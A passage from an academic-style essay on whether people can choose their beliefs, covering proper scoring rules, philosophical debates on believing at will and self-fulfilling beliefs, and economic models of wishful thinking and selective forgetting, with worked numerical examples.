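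Tsakas looks for rules that make people report honestly without giving them a reason to learn anything first. He proves that such rules exist if the cost of attention equals the average reduction in some measure of uncertainty. Let K(p) be a convex function that is lowest where the agent is most uncertain, and let G(p) be the expected payment for honestly reporting the belief p. A piece of information costs the average of K after learning minus K before, and it is worth the average of G after learning minus G before. If K curves more sharply than G at every belief, all information costs more than it earns. For example, suppose removing each unit of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, costs the agent κ dollars. Then K″ is κ/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4κ. A quadratic rule that pays up to a dollars has G″ = 2a, so the agent won't look anything up if a is less than 2κ.

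The experimenter rarely knows κ, but Tsakas shows that shrinking the payments of any proper rule far enough brings the elicited belief, with high probability, as close as desired to the one the subject would otherwise have held. Smaller payments also weaken the penalty for misreporting, so in practice the experimenter relies on subjects finding it easier to report honestly than to do research.

Paid forecasters knowingly change their beliefs for money when the change comes from evidence, but they can't choose in advance which direction their beliefs will move.

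### Believing at will

Without a pill, the forecaster may be unable to make herself believe 0.9, even if she wants to. In 1988 William Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a British colony, and then imagined offering them $500 million to do it. Most people would want the money but find that they can't form the belief. Joyce similarly says that believing is not an action. He treats scores as a way for other people to assess someone's beliefs, and does not assume that people choose their beliefs to improve their scores.

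Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" that the obstacle is more than a quirk of human psychology. To believe something is to take it to be true. If the forecaster could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire them whether or not they were true, and she would know this about herself. If she remembered producing a belief simply by deciding to, she couldn't regard it as her view of how things are, so it would no longer be a belief. She would therefore have to be unaware, each time, that she had willed the belief, and Williams asked how she could then ever know that she had the ability.

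Barbara Winters replied in 1979 that a person can know she once acquired a belief at will, provided she now thinks she has good grounds for it. Winters ruled out only holding a belief while thinking that nothing connected with its truth sustains it. In 1990, Jonathan Bennett imagined a community whose members can will themselves to believe things but immediately forget having done so. They could learn from general observation that they have this power, even though none of them could identify a present belief of her own as willed. Bennett still doubted that real people can believe at will, but his example shows that Williams did not prove it impossible.

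Alston's colony example is also extreme, because the evidence against the belief is overwhelming. Carl Ginet described a man who is fifty miles from home when his wife asks whether he locked the front door. He vaguely remembers locking it, and turning back would be a nuisance, so he decides to believe that he did and drives on. A critic could say that he only decides to stop worrying, or to act as if the door were locked. But if people can directly control their beliefs, they are most likely to be able to do so when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about rain seldom supports 0.70 over 0.72, and under the matching mechanism moving from one to the other costs only 0.0002 of the prize.

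It is easier to explain how someone could change her belief indirectly. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to take holy water and have masses said, expecting belief to follow. A forecaster can choose which reports to read and which to remember. Suppose she starts with a 0.5 probability of rain and sees four independent forecasts, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. Two say rain and two say dry, so together they should leave her at 0.5. If she rereads the two that say rain until she has forgotten the others, her probability of rain will be 0.84. She never decides to believe anything, and each forecast she remembers is genuine. The method fails if she remembers how she selected the forecasts and allows for it.

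A proper scoring rule gives her no reason to start reading selectively. While her belief is still 0.5, she can see that moving it to 0.84 would lower her chance of winning by about 0.06. Someone who knowingly starts reading selectively must want something besides the score.

Williams described a father who wants to believe that his son, reported lost at sea, is alive. A hypnotist might help the father if he only wants to stop grieving, but not if he wants his son to be alive. Similarly, a pill that changes the forecaster's belief can give her the pleasure of expecting to win the prize, but it can't improve her chance of winning.

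### Is a reward a reason to believe?

Suppose a sponsor offers the forecaster $1,000 if she believes at noon that rain has probability 0.9, and checks with a brain scanner so that she can't lie. If the prize for accuracy is $8, taking a pill that gives her this belief costs her 16 cents in expected winnings, so she clearly has a good reason to take it. Philosophers disagree about whether she also has a reason to hold the belief.

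Derek Parfit said that a sponsor's offer to pay a forecaster for believing it will rain gives her no reason to believe it. On his view, the money is a reason to want the belief and to bring it about, but only evidence about the weather can be a reason for the belief itself. Nishi Shah supported this conclusion by observing that when the forecaster asks herself whether to believe that it will rain, she finds herself asking whether it will rain, and the offer has no bearing on that. If a reason for belief must be something a person could reason from in forming the belief, the offer isn't a reason for belief.

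Susanna Rinard thinks that reasons for belief work like reasons for anything else, so a large enough benefit can justify a belief. She is willing to grant that nobody can believe something without evidence. Even so, the evidence might make the belief possible while the money is the person's reason for holding it. Similarly, someone needs a ladder to reach the roof, but she goes up because the roof leaks. Joyce leaves room for such reasons when he writes that epistemic considerations are only some of the reasons a person might have to alter her beliefs.

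The disagreement makes little difference to what the forecaster will do if she has a pill, but it matters more if she has only her own reasoning. If Shah is right, the sponsor's money can change her belief only by getting her to do something, such as take a pill or avoid the bad news, so no sum will change it if she has no such action available. Alston's example suggests that he is right about beliefs that the evidence firmly contradicts, but it is weaker evidence about a shift from 0.70 to 0.72.

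### When the belief changes the facts

The sponsor's scanner makes a belief valuable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described cases in which adopting a belief changes the facts, so even a person who wants only accurate beliefs seems to have a reason to change hers.

In one case, Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss prefers unassuming people, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. If she believes with probability x that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. For example, if x is 0.7, her chance is 0.3. Only a belief of 0.5 matches the chance it produces.

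Suppose Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him: if he believes with probability x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. His expected squared error is then x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a belief of one half and zero at either extreme. If Bob believes 0.5 and understands his situation, he can see that certainty either way would be more accurate. The squared penalty is strictly proper, but that guarantees immodesty (expecting one's own belief to be the most accurate) only when the belief doesn't affect the facts.

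The hardest case is known as Imps. Emily is in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If q is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − q/2. Emily must settle on a degree of belief that the first child is there, and another for each of the ten that the child will come out. The table shows her expected squared errors when her degree of belief for each summerhouse child equals 1 − q/2.

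| Belief about the child in view | Chance that each other child comes out | Error on the child in view | Expected error on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily believes what she sees, she has to guess about the other ten children, for a penalty of 0.25 each. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, she gets a penalty of 1 for that error but knows exactly what the others will do. The denial therefore lowers her total penalty from 2.5 to 1.

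With n children in the summerhouse, Emily's expected total penalty under the quadratic rule is 1 + (n − 4)(q/2 − q²/4), where q is her degree of belief in what she sees. With four children, every degree of belief does equally well, and with more than four, a belief of 0 does best. This result depends partly on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so under it Emily would not lower her belief to 0. With ten children, she would do best by lowering it to about 0.06, for an expected total penalty of 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she fully believed what she sees.

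Suppose someone pays Emily according to the squared errors in her reports. Lying won't help her. If she goes on believing in the child but reports 0, she loses 1 for the false report and 2.5 on the other ten children, who remain unpredictable, for a total of 3.5. She gains only if she actually stops believing. The argument against the forecaster's pill assumed that belief affects payment only through the report, which is false here because the children read Emily's mind. If she had the pill and cared only about the money, she would take it, fully understanding what it does.

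Most people think Emily would still be irrational to deny that there is a child in front of her. Greaves tried several decision theories on her cases, including some that assess a belief by what adopting it would indicate and others that assess it by what adopting it would cause. A variant of the causal theory handled most cases well, but no theory she considered gave the intuitive answer in Imps. She took this to support the view that our ordinary idea of rational belief does not fit a theory on which beliefs are rational when they have accurate consequences.

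### Replies to Greaves's cases

Selim Berker would give up the consequentialist theory. In one of his examples, an atheist scientist can win a grant from a religious organisation only by coming to believe in God, and the grant will lead to many true beliefs. He argues that neither the grant nor Emily's bargain makes it rational to believe something against the evidence. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss. Berker makes the parallel complaint that accuracy theories ignore the separateness of propositions. This explains what seems wrong in Imps, where Emily trades one proposition against ten. It doesn't apply to Bob's leap, which involves only one proposition, though many people are also less sure that Bob would be doing anything wrong.

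Jennifer Carr argued that defenders of the accuracy approach face a dilemma. Their arguments for obeying the laws of probability compare beliefs against one fixed set of facts. If they switch to an ordinary decision rule, which counts the effects of adopting a belief, those arguments no longer work and Emily should take the bargain. If they keep the facts fixed, Emily should believe what she sees, but they must explain why someone who aims at accuracy should ignore accuracy she could easily have.

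Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also think that philosophers have treated two separate projects as one. They argue that propriety can't be a correct norm for epistemic decision theory, properly understood. Many results in the field depend on that norm, so they describe their aim as partly destructive.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein try to answer the half of Carr's dilemma that keeps the facts fixed. They distinguish being in a state of belief from the act of getting oneself into it. An act is good if it changes the world for the better, so Emily may have reason to prefer making herself disbelieve. A belief is supposed to fit the world as it is, so we should judge it by how well it fits and give it no credit for changing the world. By that standard, Emily should believe that there is a child in front of her.

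This solves the problem only if a defender of accuracy can accept that a rational person may end up with less accurate beliefs than she could have had. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they don't think rational belief is a matter of bringing about accuracy. Berker could reply that they have saved the theory by giving up the part he objected to. This dispute doesn't change what Emily would earn. If she took the pill to collect the payment, Konek and Levinstein could approve of her taking it and still criticise the belief it gave her.

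## How do economic models treat people who choose their beliefs?

The forecaster who refused the pill cared only about her chance of winning the prize. Suppose she also enjoys expecting to win. The pill would raise her belief in rain from 0.7 to 0.9, which would lower her actual chance of winning by 0.02 and raise the chance she perceives by 0.16. If she values the pleasure of expecting to win more than an eighth as much as winning, she has a good reason to take the pill.

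Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress people feel now about the future. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, trace the idea to the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that people care about the future only because expecting it affects how they feel today. In 1987 George Loewenstein used it to explain why someone might bring forward an unpleasant experience to shorten the dread, or postpone a pleasant one to savour the anticipation. If beliefs can make people feel better, a theorist has to explain why people don't believe whatever would please them most.

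### Comfort against mistakes

In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed that comforting beliefs lead to bad decisions. Their example was a worker considering a job in a dangerous industry. Once she takes the job, she can reduce her fear by playing down the danger, but then she may not bother with safety equipment.

Suppose, for example, that an accident next year would cost the worker 100 units and has a true chance of 0.10. Equipment that prevents it will go on sale for 4 units, so she will buy it if she believes the chance of an accident is at least 0.04. Meanwhile, fear reduces her well-being by 50 units times the chance she believes. Lowering her belief from 0.10 to 0.04 spares her 3 units of fear, and she still buys the equipment. Lowering it to zero would spare her another 2 units, but she would then skip the equipment, saving 4 units and facing an expected loss of 10, so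 she stops at 0.04. If fear instead reduced her well-being by 200 units times the believed chance, going from 0.04 to zero would spare her 8 units. That exceeds the expected loss minus the savings, which is 6 units, so she would convince herself that the job was safe.

In this model, the worker chooses her belief and judges that choice by the true probabilities. She chooses the industry knowing that she will later deceive herself about it.

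Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, extended the trade-off to a whole lifetime. In their model, a person's happiness at any moment, which they call felicity, is the utility she expects over her life, calculated with her subjective probabilities. Her well-being is the average of her felicity over all periods, calculated with the true probabilities. Optimal expectations are the subjective probabilities that maximize her well-being. She can't believe in something impossible, so she can be convinced that she will win a lottery only if she has a ticket. Within that limit, distorting her beliefs lowers her well-being only through the decisions it leads her to make.

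Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism usually improves well-being, because small distortions in belief do little harm to decisions, just as they only slightly lower a forecaster's expected score. In their model, investors overestimate their returns, and consumers save too little because they are too optimistic about their future incomes.

The same definition gives a surprising answer for a forecaster. Suppose she reports today under the matching-probabilities mechanism and learns tomorrow whether she has won a prize worth 1. If she doesn't discount the future, her felicity today is her perceived expected payoff, and her felicity tomorrow will equal her actual expected payoff on average. With a belief p supported by her evidence and a chosen belief p̂, her well-being is

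½[½(1 + p̂²) + ½(1 + 2pp̂ − p̂²)] = ½(1 + pp̂).

The squared terms cancel, so well-being rises steadily with p̂. If her evidence supports 0.7, honest belief gives her 0.745 and certainty of rain gives her 0.85. She should become certain of rain even if her evidence gives it only a small chance. Under the quadratic rule, she should become certain of whichever outcome her evidence favours. Under the logarithmic rule, with evidence of 0.7, she should stop at about 0.90, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

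Raising the prize would not make her more accurate, because her pleasure in expecting the prize and her loss from misjudging the weather would grow by the same factor. Brunnermeier and Parker observe that people tend to be more accurate when they have more to lose, and mention weather forecasters as professionals who predict very well. Their model can allow for accurate forecasters, but only if the forecasters stand to lose something besides the score, such as a job.

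### A price on the distortion itself

Caplin and Leahy charge the agent directly for moving her belief. They don't model how she moves it, whether by selective memory, selective attention or something else. They assume only that a belief is harder to hold the more plainly the evidence contradicts it. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For rain, the cost is

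(1/θ)[p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))],

where a larger θ makes distortion cheaper. The agent chooses p̂ to maximize the utility she perceives minus this cost.

Suppose rain is worth Δ more to her than dry weather, whatever she does. Raising her belief slightly adds Δ to her perceived utility for each unit of belief, and the cost rises at a rate of 1/θ times the difference between the log odds of p̂ and those of p. Setting the two equal gives

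p̂/(1 − p̂) = e^(θΔ) × p/(1 − p).

In a set of slides, Leahy (2017) gives the corresponding formula for any number of outcomes. The agent multiplies each probability by e raised to θ times the outcome's utility, then rescales the results to add up to one. Wishful thinking changes beliefs most when the evidence is inconclusive. If e^(θΔ) is 2, for example, she doubles the odds of rain, which raises a belief of 0.7 to 0.82 but a belief of 0.01 only to 0.02, and leaves an impossible event impossible.

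Burgh and Melo showed in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) that beliefs tilt towards high-utility outcomes under a broad class of such costs, not only the Kullback–Leibler formula.

The true probability p appears only in the cost of distortion. Unlike Akerlof and Dickens's worker, the agent never uses it to work out what her decisions are likely to earn. Caplin and Leahy base this on Jevons's view that people maximize their present happiness, and suggest that later models could add a concern for future mistakes.

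This omission matters for a forecaster. Under the matching mechanism, a prize of M gives an honest reporter a stake in rain of p̂M, so her chosen belief satisfies

ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + θMp̂.

With θ = 1 and evidence that supports 0.7, a prize of 1 leads her to a belief of 0.84 and a prize of 2 leads her to a belief of 0.94. The larger prize for accuracy makes her belief less accurate because it is more pleasant to expect and she ignores her lower chance of getting it.

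Caplin and Leahy also describe a version in which agents choose how to interpret each new piece of information instead of choosing their final belief. These agents misread the information, but then combine it correctly with their earlier beliefs. They tend to read it as confirming what they already thought, so two people who start out disagreeing can move further apart after seeing the same information.

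### Fear of an electric shock

Engelmann and colleagues combine a cost of acting on a wrong belief with a cost of distortion itself. Their agent sees a striped pattern that leans left or right, reports how likely it is to lean right, and then waits to find out whether she will receive an electric shock. Only one kind of pattern can bring a shock, and her answer has no effect on it. The model uses these symbols:

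- p is her initial belief that the pattern leans right, and p̂ is the belief she adopts and reports.
- M is the value of the accuracy prize, which she can win through the matching mechanism.
- q is the chance of a shock if the pattern is the dangerous kind. Here q is not a report, as it was in earlier formulas.
- Z is the harm a shock does to her.
- σ is the weight she gives to dread of a shock, compared with the shock itself.
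- λ is the size of the mental cost of self-deception, which is higher when the pattern is easier to see.

Suppose right-leaning patterns are the dangerous kind. The agent's total utility has four parts:

U = ½(1 + 2pp̂ − p̂²)M − pqZ − σp̂qZ − λ(p̂ − p)².

The first part is her actual expected payoff from the accuracy prize. The second is the harm she should expect from the shock, which depends on her initial belief because deceiving herself doesn't make the shock less likely. The third is her dread while she waits, which depends on what she now believes. The last is the mental effort of changing her belief.

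To find her best belief, take the derivative of U with respect to p̂ and set it to zero:

(p − p̂)M − σqZ + 2λ(p − p̂) = 0.

Solving for p̂ gives

p̂ = p − σqZ/(M + 2λ).

The second derivative is −(M + 2λ), so this is a maximum. If left-leaning patterns are the dangerous kind, her dread is σ(1 − p̂)qZ, and the same steps give

p̂ = p + σqZ/(M + 2λ).

She moves her belief away from the frightening possibility by the same amount in both cases. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by the difference between the two beliefs:

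W = 2σqZ/(M + 2λ).

Suppose she initially thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the pattern leans right, with M = 1, λ = 0.5 and σqZ = 0.2. She adopts a belief of 0.5 if right-leaning patterns are dangerous and 0.7 if left-leaning ones are. Either shift of 0.1 reduces her dread by 0.02, lowers her expected winnings by 0.005 and takes 0.005 in mental effort, for a net gain of 0.01.

According to the formula, people should deceive themselves more when the harm is greater, and less when the pattern is clearer or the accuracy prize is larger. The mental cost also answers an objection that Mayraz raised in *Priors and Desires* (2011) to models like those of Akerlof and Dickens and of Brunnermeier and Parker. If a false belief's only drawback is the bad decisions it causes, people should hold extreme beliefs when little depends on them. With λ = 0, the gap in the example would be 0.4/M, which grows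 as the prize shrinks until both beliefs reach 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, the gap never exceeds 0.4, even with no prize.

Assuming that distorting beliefs takes mental effort also helps answer another objection. Ran Spiegler argued in 2008 that models like Brunnermeier and Parker's can't explain why people avoid frightening information, such as the result of a medical test. If distortion takes no effort, a person can take the test and still believe what she likes about anything that remains possible. Engelmann and colleagues reply that clear evidence raises λ, making distortion harder, so a person who wants to keep a comforting belief has a reason to avoid the evidence.

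### Looking forward to the accuracy prize

The agent in this model dreads the shock but takes no pleasure in expecting to win the accuracy prize. If she can feel one, she can presumably feel the other. Let s be the weight she gives to enjoying the payment she now expects, compared with the payment itself. Her perceived expected payoff is ½(1 + p̂²)M, so this adds

s × ½(1 + p̂²)M

to her utility and sp̂M to the derivative. When right-leaning patterns are dangerous, the condition for the best belief becomes

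(p − p̂)M + sp̂M − σqZ + 2λ(p − p̂) = 0,

and with the other case treated in the same way,

p̂ = [(M + 2λ)p ∓ σqZ]/[(1 − s)M + 2λ],

with the minus sign for dangerous right-leaning patterns and the plus sign for dangerous left-leaning ones. The gap is now

W = 2σqZ/[(1 − s)M + 2λ].

These formulas hold if (1 − s)M + 2λ is positive and both beliefs lie between 0 and 1.

With the earlier numbers and s = 0.5, the chosen beliefs are 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67, and 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93. The gap between them widens from 0.20 to 0.27, and both now exceed the 0.6 that her evidence supports. Even when right-leaning patterns can bring a shock, she overestimates the chance that the pattern leans right. The matching mechanism pays her more if it does, and her pleasure in expecting that payment outweighs her dread of the shock.

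A larger prize increases the loss from a wrong belief, which narrows the gap, but it also makes confidence more enjoyable, which widens it. The factor 1 − s in the denominator shows which effect is stronger. The table gives the gap for an agent whose evidence supports 0.3, again with λ = 0.5 and σqZ = 0.2.

| Weight s on enjoying the expected payment | Gap with no prize | Gap with a prize of 0.5 | Chosen beliefs with a prize of 0.5 |
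|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 and 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 and 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 and 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.33 and 0.87 |

The prize reduces the gap only if s is below 1. At s = 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 the prize increases wishful thinking. Brunnermeier and Parker's equal weighting of today and tomorrow corresponds to s = 1, which is why the size of the prize made no difference to their forecaster. Caplin and Leahy's agent considers only the payoff she perceives, as though s were extremely large, so a bigger prize makes her less accurate.

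Engelmann and colleagues analyse the same extension in an online appendix. The appendix to a 2022 version of their paper derives the same formula for the gap, with σₘ in place of s. They conclude that the effects of the prize, the clarity of the pattern and the harm from the shock all keep the same sign. The effects of clarity and harm do so wherever the formula applies, but the effect of the prize does so only if σₘ is below 1, a condition they don't state. They may have thought it obvious that people care less about looking forward to money than about getting it. That seems reasonable for a prize of €1 or €20 that a volunteer will collect within about an hour. But the model has no upper limit on σₘ, and people who buy lottery tickets for the pleasure of hoping may well have a value above 1.

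Even when s is below 1, a smaller gap doesn't always mean more accurate beliefs. In the example with evidence for 0.6 and s = 0.5, doubling the prize from 1 to 2 narrows the gap from 0.27 to 0.20. But the chosen beliefs rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and from 0.93 to 1, so both move further from the evidence. An experimenter who looked only at the gap would think that the larger prize had made beliefs more accurate.

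The upward drift depends on the payment scheme. If the random draw in the laboratory was uniform, subjects in effect faced the quadratic rule. Substituting that rule's actual and perceived payoffs into the model gives a gap of

σqZ/[(1 − s)M + λ].

With the original numbers, the agent's belief is 0.53 or 0.67 when s = 0, and 0.55 or 0.75 when s = 0.5. Savouring the prize makes her surer of whichever direction her evidence favours, where before it always pushed her towards "right". The prize still narrows the gap only if s is below 1.

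In a 2019 version of their paper, Engelmann and colleagues gave the gap without savouring as σ/(M + λ), where σ stood for what is written here as σqZ. The formula didn't follow from their stated payoff, and they later corrected it. It happens to be the right formula for the quadratic version.

### Does anyone actually choose?

All these models describe an agent who picks the best belief available, but they differ in how aware the agent is of doing so. Akerlof and Dickens's worker foresees her own self-deception. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinkers know what an unbiased expert would say and choose to believe otherwise, on the grounds that experts are often wrong. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process as hard-wired and subconscious, and assume that people don't know their beliefs may be biased.

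It would be hard to choose beliefs consciously in the way the formulas describe. To work out that she should believe 0.5, the agent in the shock example must use her initial belief of 0.6. She must then stop believing 0.6 while still acting on the result of the calculation. Caplin and Leahy say that the models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Brunnermeier and Parker in a sense divide a person into two selves, one who knows the true probabilities and chooses the beliefs, and another who lives with those beliefs. They add that Brunnermeier and Parker's model would make literal sense if parents chose their children's beliefs. The model is harder to apply to someone who chooses her own beliefs repeatedly, because she would have to keep switching between knowing the truth and not knowing it.

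The formulas can be right even if the agent does none of this consciously. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start with optimistic beliefs and then work to correct them, putting in more effort when mistakes would do more harm. A person who does this might behave as if she had chosen the best compromise between comfort and accuracy, without ever comparing the two. The predictions are the same as if she had chosen consciously. Wishful thinking should still respond to the size of the prize and the severity of the harm, so an experiment that varies them tests whether people weigh the benefits of a belief against its harms at all, consciously or not.

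Engelmann and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people don't, since larger accuracy prizes reduced wishful thinking only when people could see the pattern more clearly by trying harder. Insensitivity to the prize could also mean that s is close to 1, but then a worse harm should still increase wishful thinking. Larger monetary losses made their participants more anxious without clearly increasing wishful thinking.

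They therefore proposed a revised model in which the agent can deceive herself without penalty up to some limit L, but no further. Clearer evidence lowers the limit. The agent moves her belief by σqZ/M or by L, whichever is smaller. With σqZ = 0.2 and L = 0.05, she moves it by 0.05 for any prize M up to 4, and a worse shock doesn't change this. One can still describe her as optimizing, but Engelmann and colleagues also suggest a simpler interpretation, in which a fixed amount of self-deception happens automatically. In their first experiment the pattern was on the screen for only 150 milliseconds, and in the 2019 version they described the result as an instantaneous kind of self-deception that left little room for deliberate reasoning. They thought incentives might matter more when people have time to reason their way to a comforting conclusion.

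Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, also let their agent distort her beliefs without penalty, up to a limit. She can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.25 and she wants rain, a 0.7 probability of rain becomes 0.875, and any probability of 0.8 or more becomes 1. She can therefore assign zero probability to an unlikely bad outcome, which Caplin and Leahy's agent never does.

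In Mayraz's model, people take their beliefs as given rather than choosing them, but what they want to be true affects those beliefs as though it were evidence. The model multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(ψ × payoff) and then rescales the results to sum to one. A positive ψ makes a person optimistic, and a negative ψ makes her pessimistic. Caplin and Leahy derive the same formula from a costly choice, with θ in place of ψ, so the fact that someone's beliefs fit the formula can't show whether she chose them.

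The two theories differ about timing. Caplin and Leahy's agent can choose her belief together with her action, while Mayraz's agent is biased only by interests she already has. Mayraz cites a 1968 study by Robert Knox and James Inkster, who found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse after placing a bet than while waiting in line to place it.

The same could happen to a forecaster with no interest in the weather beyond her payment. If her evidence supports 0.7, in Mayraz's theory she would report 0.7 under the matching mechanism. That report gives her a stake in rain worth 0.7 of the prize, so she wants rain. With a prize worth 1 and ψ = 1, her belief rises to 0.82, but she has already reported, so the change doesn't affect her payment. In Caplin and Leahy's model, she would raise her belief before reporting, and the weather service would pay her for a distorted report.

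## How do the predictions change with the agent's sophistication?

Akerlof and Dickens's worker knows before she takes the job that she will talk herself out of her fear, whereas Mayraz's forecaster doesn't notice that having a stake in rain has made her more confident that it will rain. Economists would call the worker sophisticated and the forecaster naive, but these terms mean little until we specify what the agent understands.

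A forecaster who understands the payment rule can tell which report is best for her, whatever she believes. If she can foresee changes in her own beliefs, she knows she will forget things or become too hopeful and may be able to allow for it. If she anticipates other people's strategies, she asks why they told her one thing and kept quiet about another. She can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, an actuary might understand every detail of the matching mechanism and still wrongly think she remembers her failures as reliably as her successes.

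People can also see a weakness in others that they miss in themselves. *Asymmetric Naïveté* measured present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to the present, in an online experiment. On a scale where 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean more bias, participants' behaviour gave an estimate of 0.82. They expected 0.87 from other people and 1.03 from themselves.

An agent can foresee one of her biases and overlook another. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) analyses an agent who allows for her present bias but doesn't expect past costs to influence her. She can start on a plan, change it along the way because of those costs, and then give up without gaining anything.

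Knowing about a bias does not remove it. The sophisticated agent in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) favours her present self as strongly as the naive agent does. She differs only in correctly predicting how her later selves will respond.

### Forgetting bad news

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) model a person who receives either bad news or no news, and who may later forget the bad news. She can't invent memories, so she can trust any bad news she remembers. If she remembers none, she has to consider whether there was none or she has forgotten it.

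Suppose a forecaster receives a warning on half of all mornings. A warning means it will certainly stay dry, and no warning means it will certainly rain. By the time she reports, she has forgotten half of the warnings. Out of 100 days, she remembers a warning on 25 and none on 75. It rains on 50 of those 75 days, so when she remembers no warning, she should assign rain a probability of 2/3 if she allows for her forgetting. If she doesn't allow for it, she will be certain of rain.

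The matching-probabilities mechanism pays her a prize of 1. The table gives her chance of winning, averaged over all days.

| Forecaster | Belief when she remembers no warning | Actual average chance of winning | Average chance implied by her beliefs when she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers every warning | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Forgets half and allows for it | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Forgets half and doesn't allow for it | 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

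On days when she remembers a warning, either forecaster reports 0 and receives a lottery that wins half the time on average. On the other days, the forecaster who allows for forgetting reports 2/3 and wins with chance ½(1 + 4/9), or 0.722. Her overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.722 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.667, which is what she expects before any news arrives. On days with no remembered warning, the naive forecaster reports 1, so she always holds the bet on rain and wins two times in three. Her overall chance is 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Before the news arrives she expects 0.75, because she thinks she will remember everything. By the time she reports, her beliefs imply an average chance of 0.875.

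A forecaster who never received warnings and reported 0.5 every day would also have a 0.625 chance of winning. The naive forecaster therefore gains nothing overall from the warnings, and if she forgot more than half of them, she would do better without them. A forecaster who allows for her own forgetting always has at least a 0.625 chance of winning, however bad her memory.

The naive forecaster's average belief in rain is 0.75, although it rains on half of the days. The other forgetful forecaster assigns rain a probability of 2/3 on three-quarters of the days and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.5. As with the satellite picture, correct updating leaves her average belief unchanged, because the more often she forgets bad news, the less reassuring a blank memory becomes. An agent who corrects for her own forgetting therefore becomes no more optimistic on average, and she loses part of the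 gain from learning because she can no longer tell some days apart.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who correct only partly for their forgetting. If our forecaster acts as though she forgot half as often as she really does, she holds a belief of 0.8 when her memory is blank. Her actual chance of winning is then 0.66, close to the 0.667 that full correction would give her, because the amount by which a remaining error lowers her chance depends on the square of that error.

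Most people can still be overconfident even if everyone updates correctly. Suppose 80% of people receive bad news about their ability and 90% of those forget it. Then 72% of the population overestimate themselves, even if they all know how forgetful people are. They overestimate slightly, while the 20% who never received bad news underestimate themselves by a lot, and the errors cancel out. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a survey in which most people think they are better than average doesn't show that they reason badly.

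The forecaster might also find good news easier to remember, perhaps because someone keeps reminding her of it. Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, studies a persuader who makes favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder. Suppose she has seen one forecast, which is right 80% of the time and was equally likely to predict rain or dry weather. If she has a 60% chance of remembering either forecast, her belief that it will rain is 0.5 when she remembers nothing. If the chances become 90% for a rain forecast and 30% for a dry one, she will remember a rain forecast more often. But when she remembers nothing, she suspects that the forecast was for dry weather, and her belief falls to 0.275. Her average belief is still 0.5.

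In this case, the manipulation slightly improves her forecasts. Her average chance of winning under the matching mechanism rises from 0.652 to 0.662 because a blank memory is now informative. It would be 0.67 if she remembered everything.

### Why anyone would want to forget

Forgetting always lowers the score of a forecaster who cares only about the prize, so Bénabou and Tirole's agent needs another motive to forget, which is to get herself to work. Suppose a task has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, success is worth 1, and present bias makes her count later rewards at 0.8 of their value when the time comes to start. She will then work only if the effort, measured in the same units as success, is less than 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The day before, she would have wanted to work if the effort was anything up to 0.6. If she could choose her later self's belief, she would set the chance of success at 0.75,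 since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Hiding bad news would work perfectly on a naive later self. A later self who knows about the motive will distrust a blank memory, and the two selves are then in effect playing a game. If the person usually faces bad news honestly, she will take a blank memory as good evidence that there was none. Hiding bad news would then make her dangerously overconfident, so she has reason to stay honest. A blank memory reassures her little if she usually hides bad news, so hiding one more piece carries less risk of overconfidence. Bénabou and Tirole find that when her present bias is moderate and forgetting takes no effort, either habit can sustain itself in the same person.

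Denial also hurts her when the news was good, because she can't fully believe it. If the effort the task requires is equally likely to be anything up to some maximum, an agent who updates correctly has an expected payoff proportional to the average square of her belief. Losing information lowers that average, just as it does under the matching mechanism, so she would always be better off remembering. Forgetting can help her only if her present bias is strong enough and the task rarely requires a lot of effort. Then doubting good news seldom stops her from working, while hiding bad news often keeps her going.

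There is some evidence that beliefs follow the need for effort. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much studying would pay off. The students' average answer rose by about 20% as the exam approached and fell by about as much afterwards. Because exam dates differed, the researchers could control for news that reached everyone at once. If these answers were sincere, the students can't have been correcting fully, because full correction rules out a predictable rise and fall in the average belief.

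### Do people allow for what they forget?

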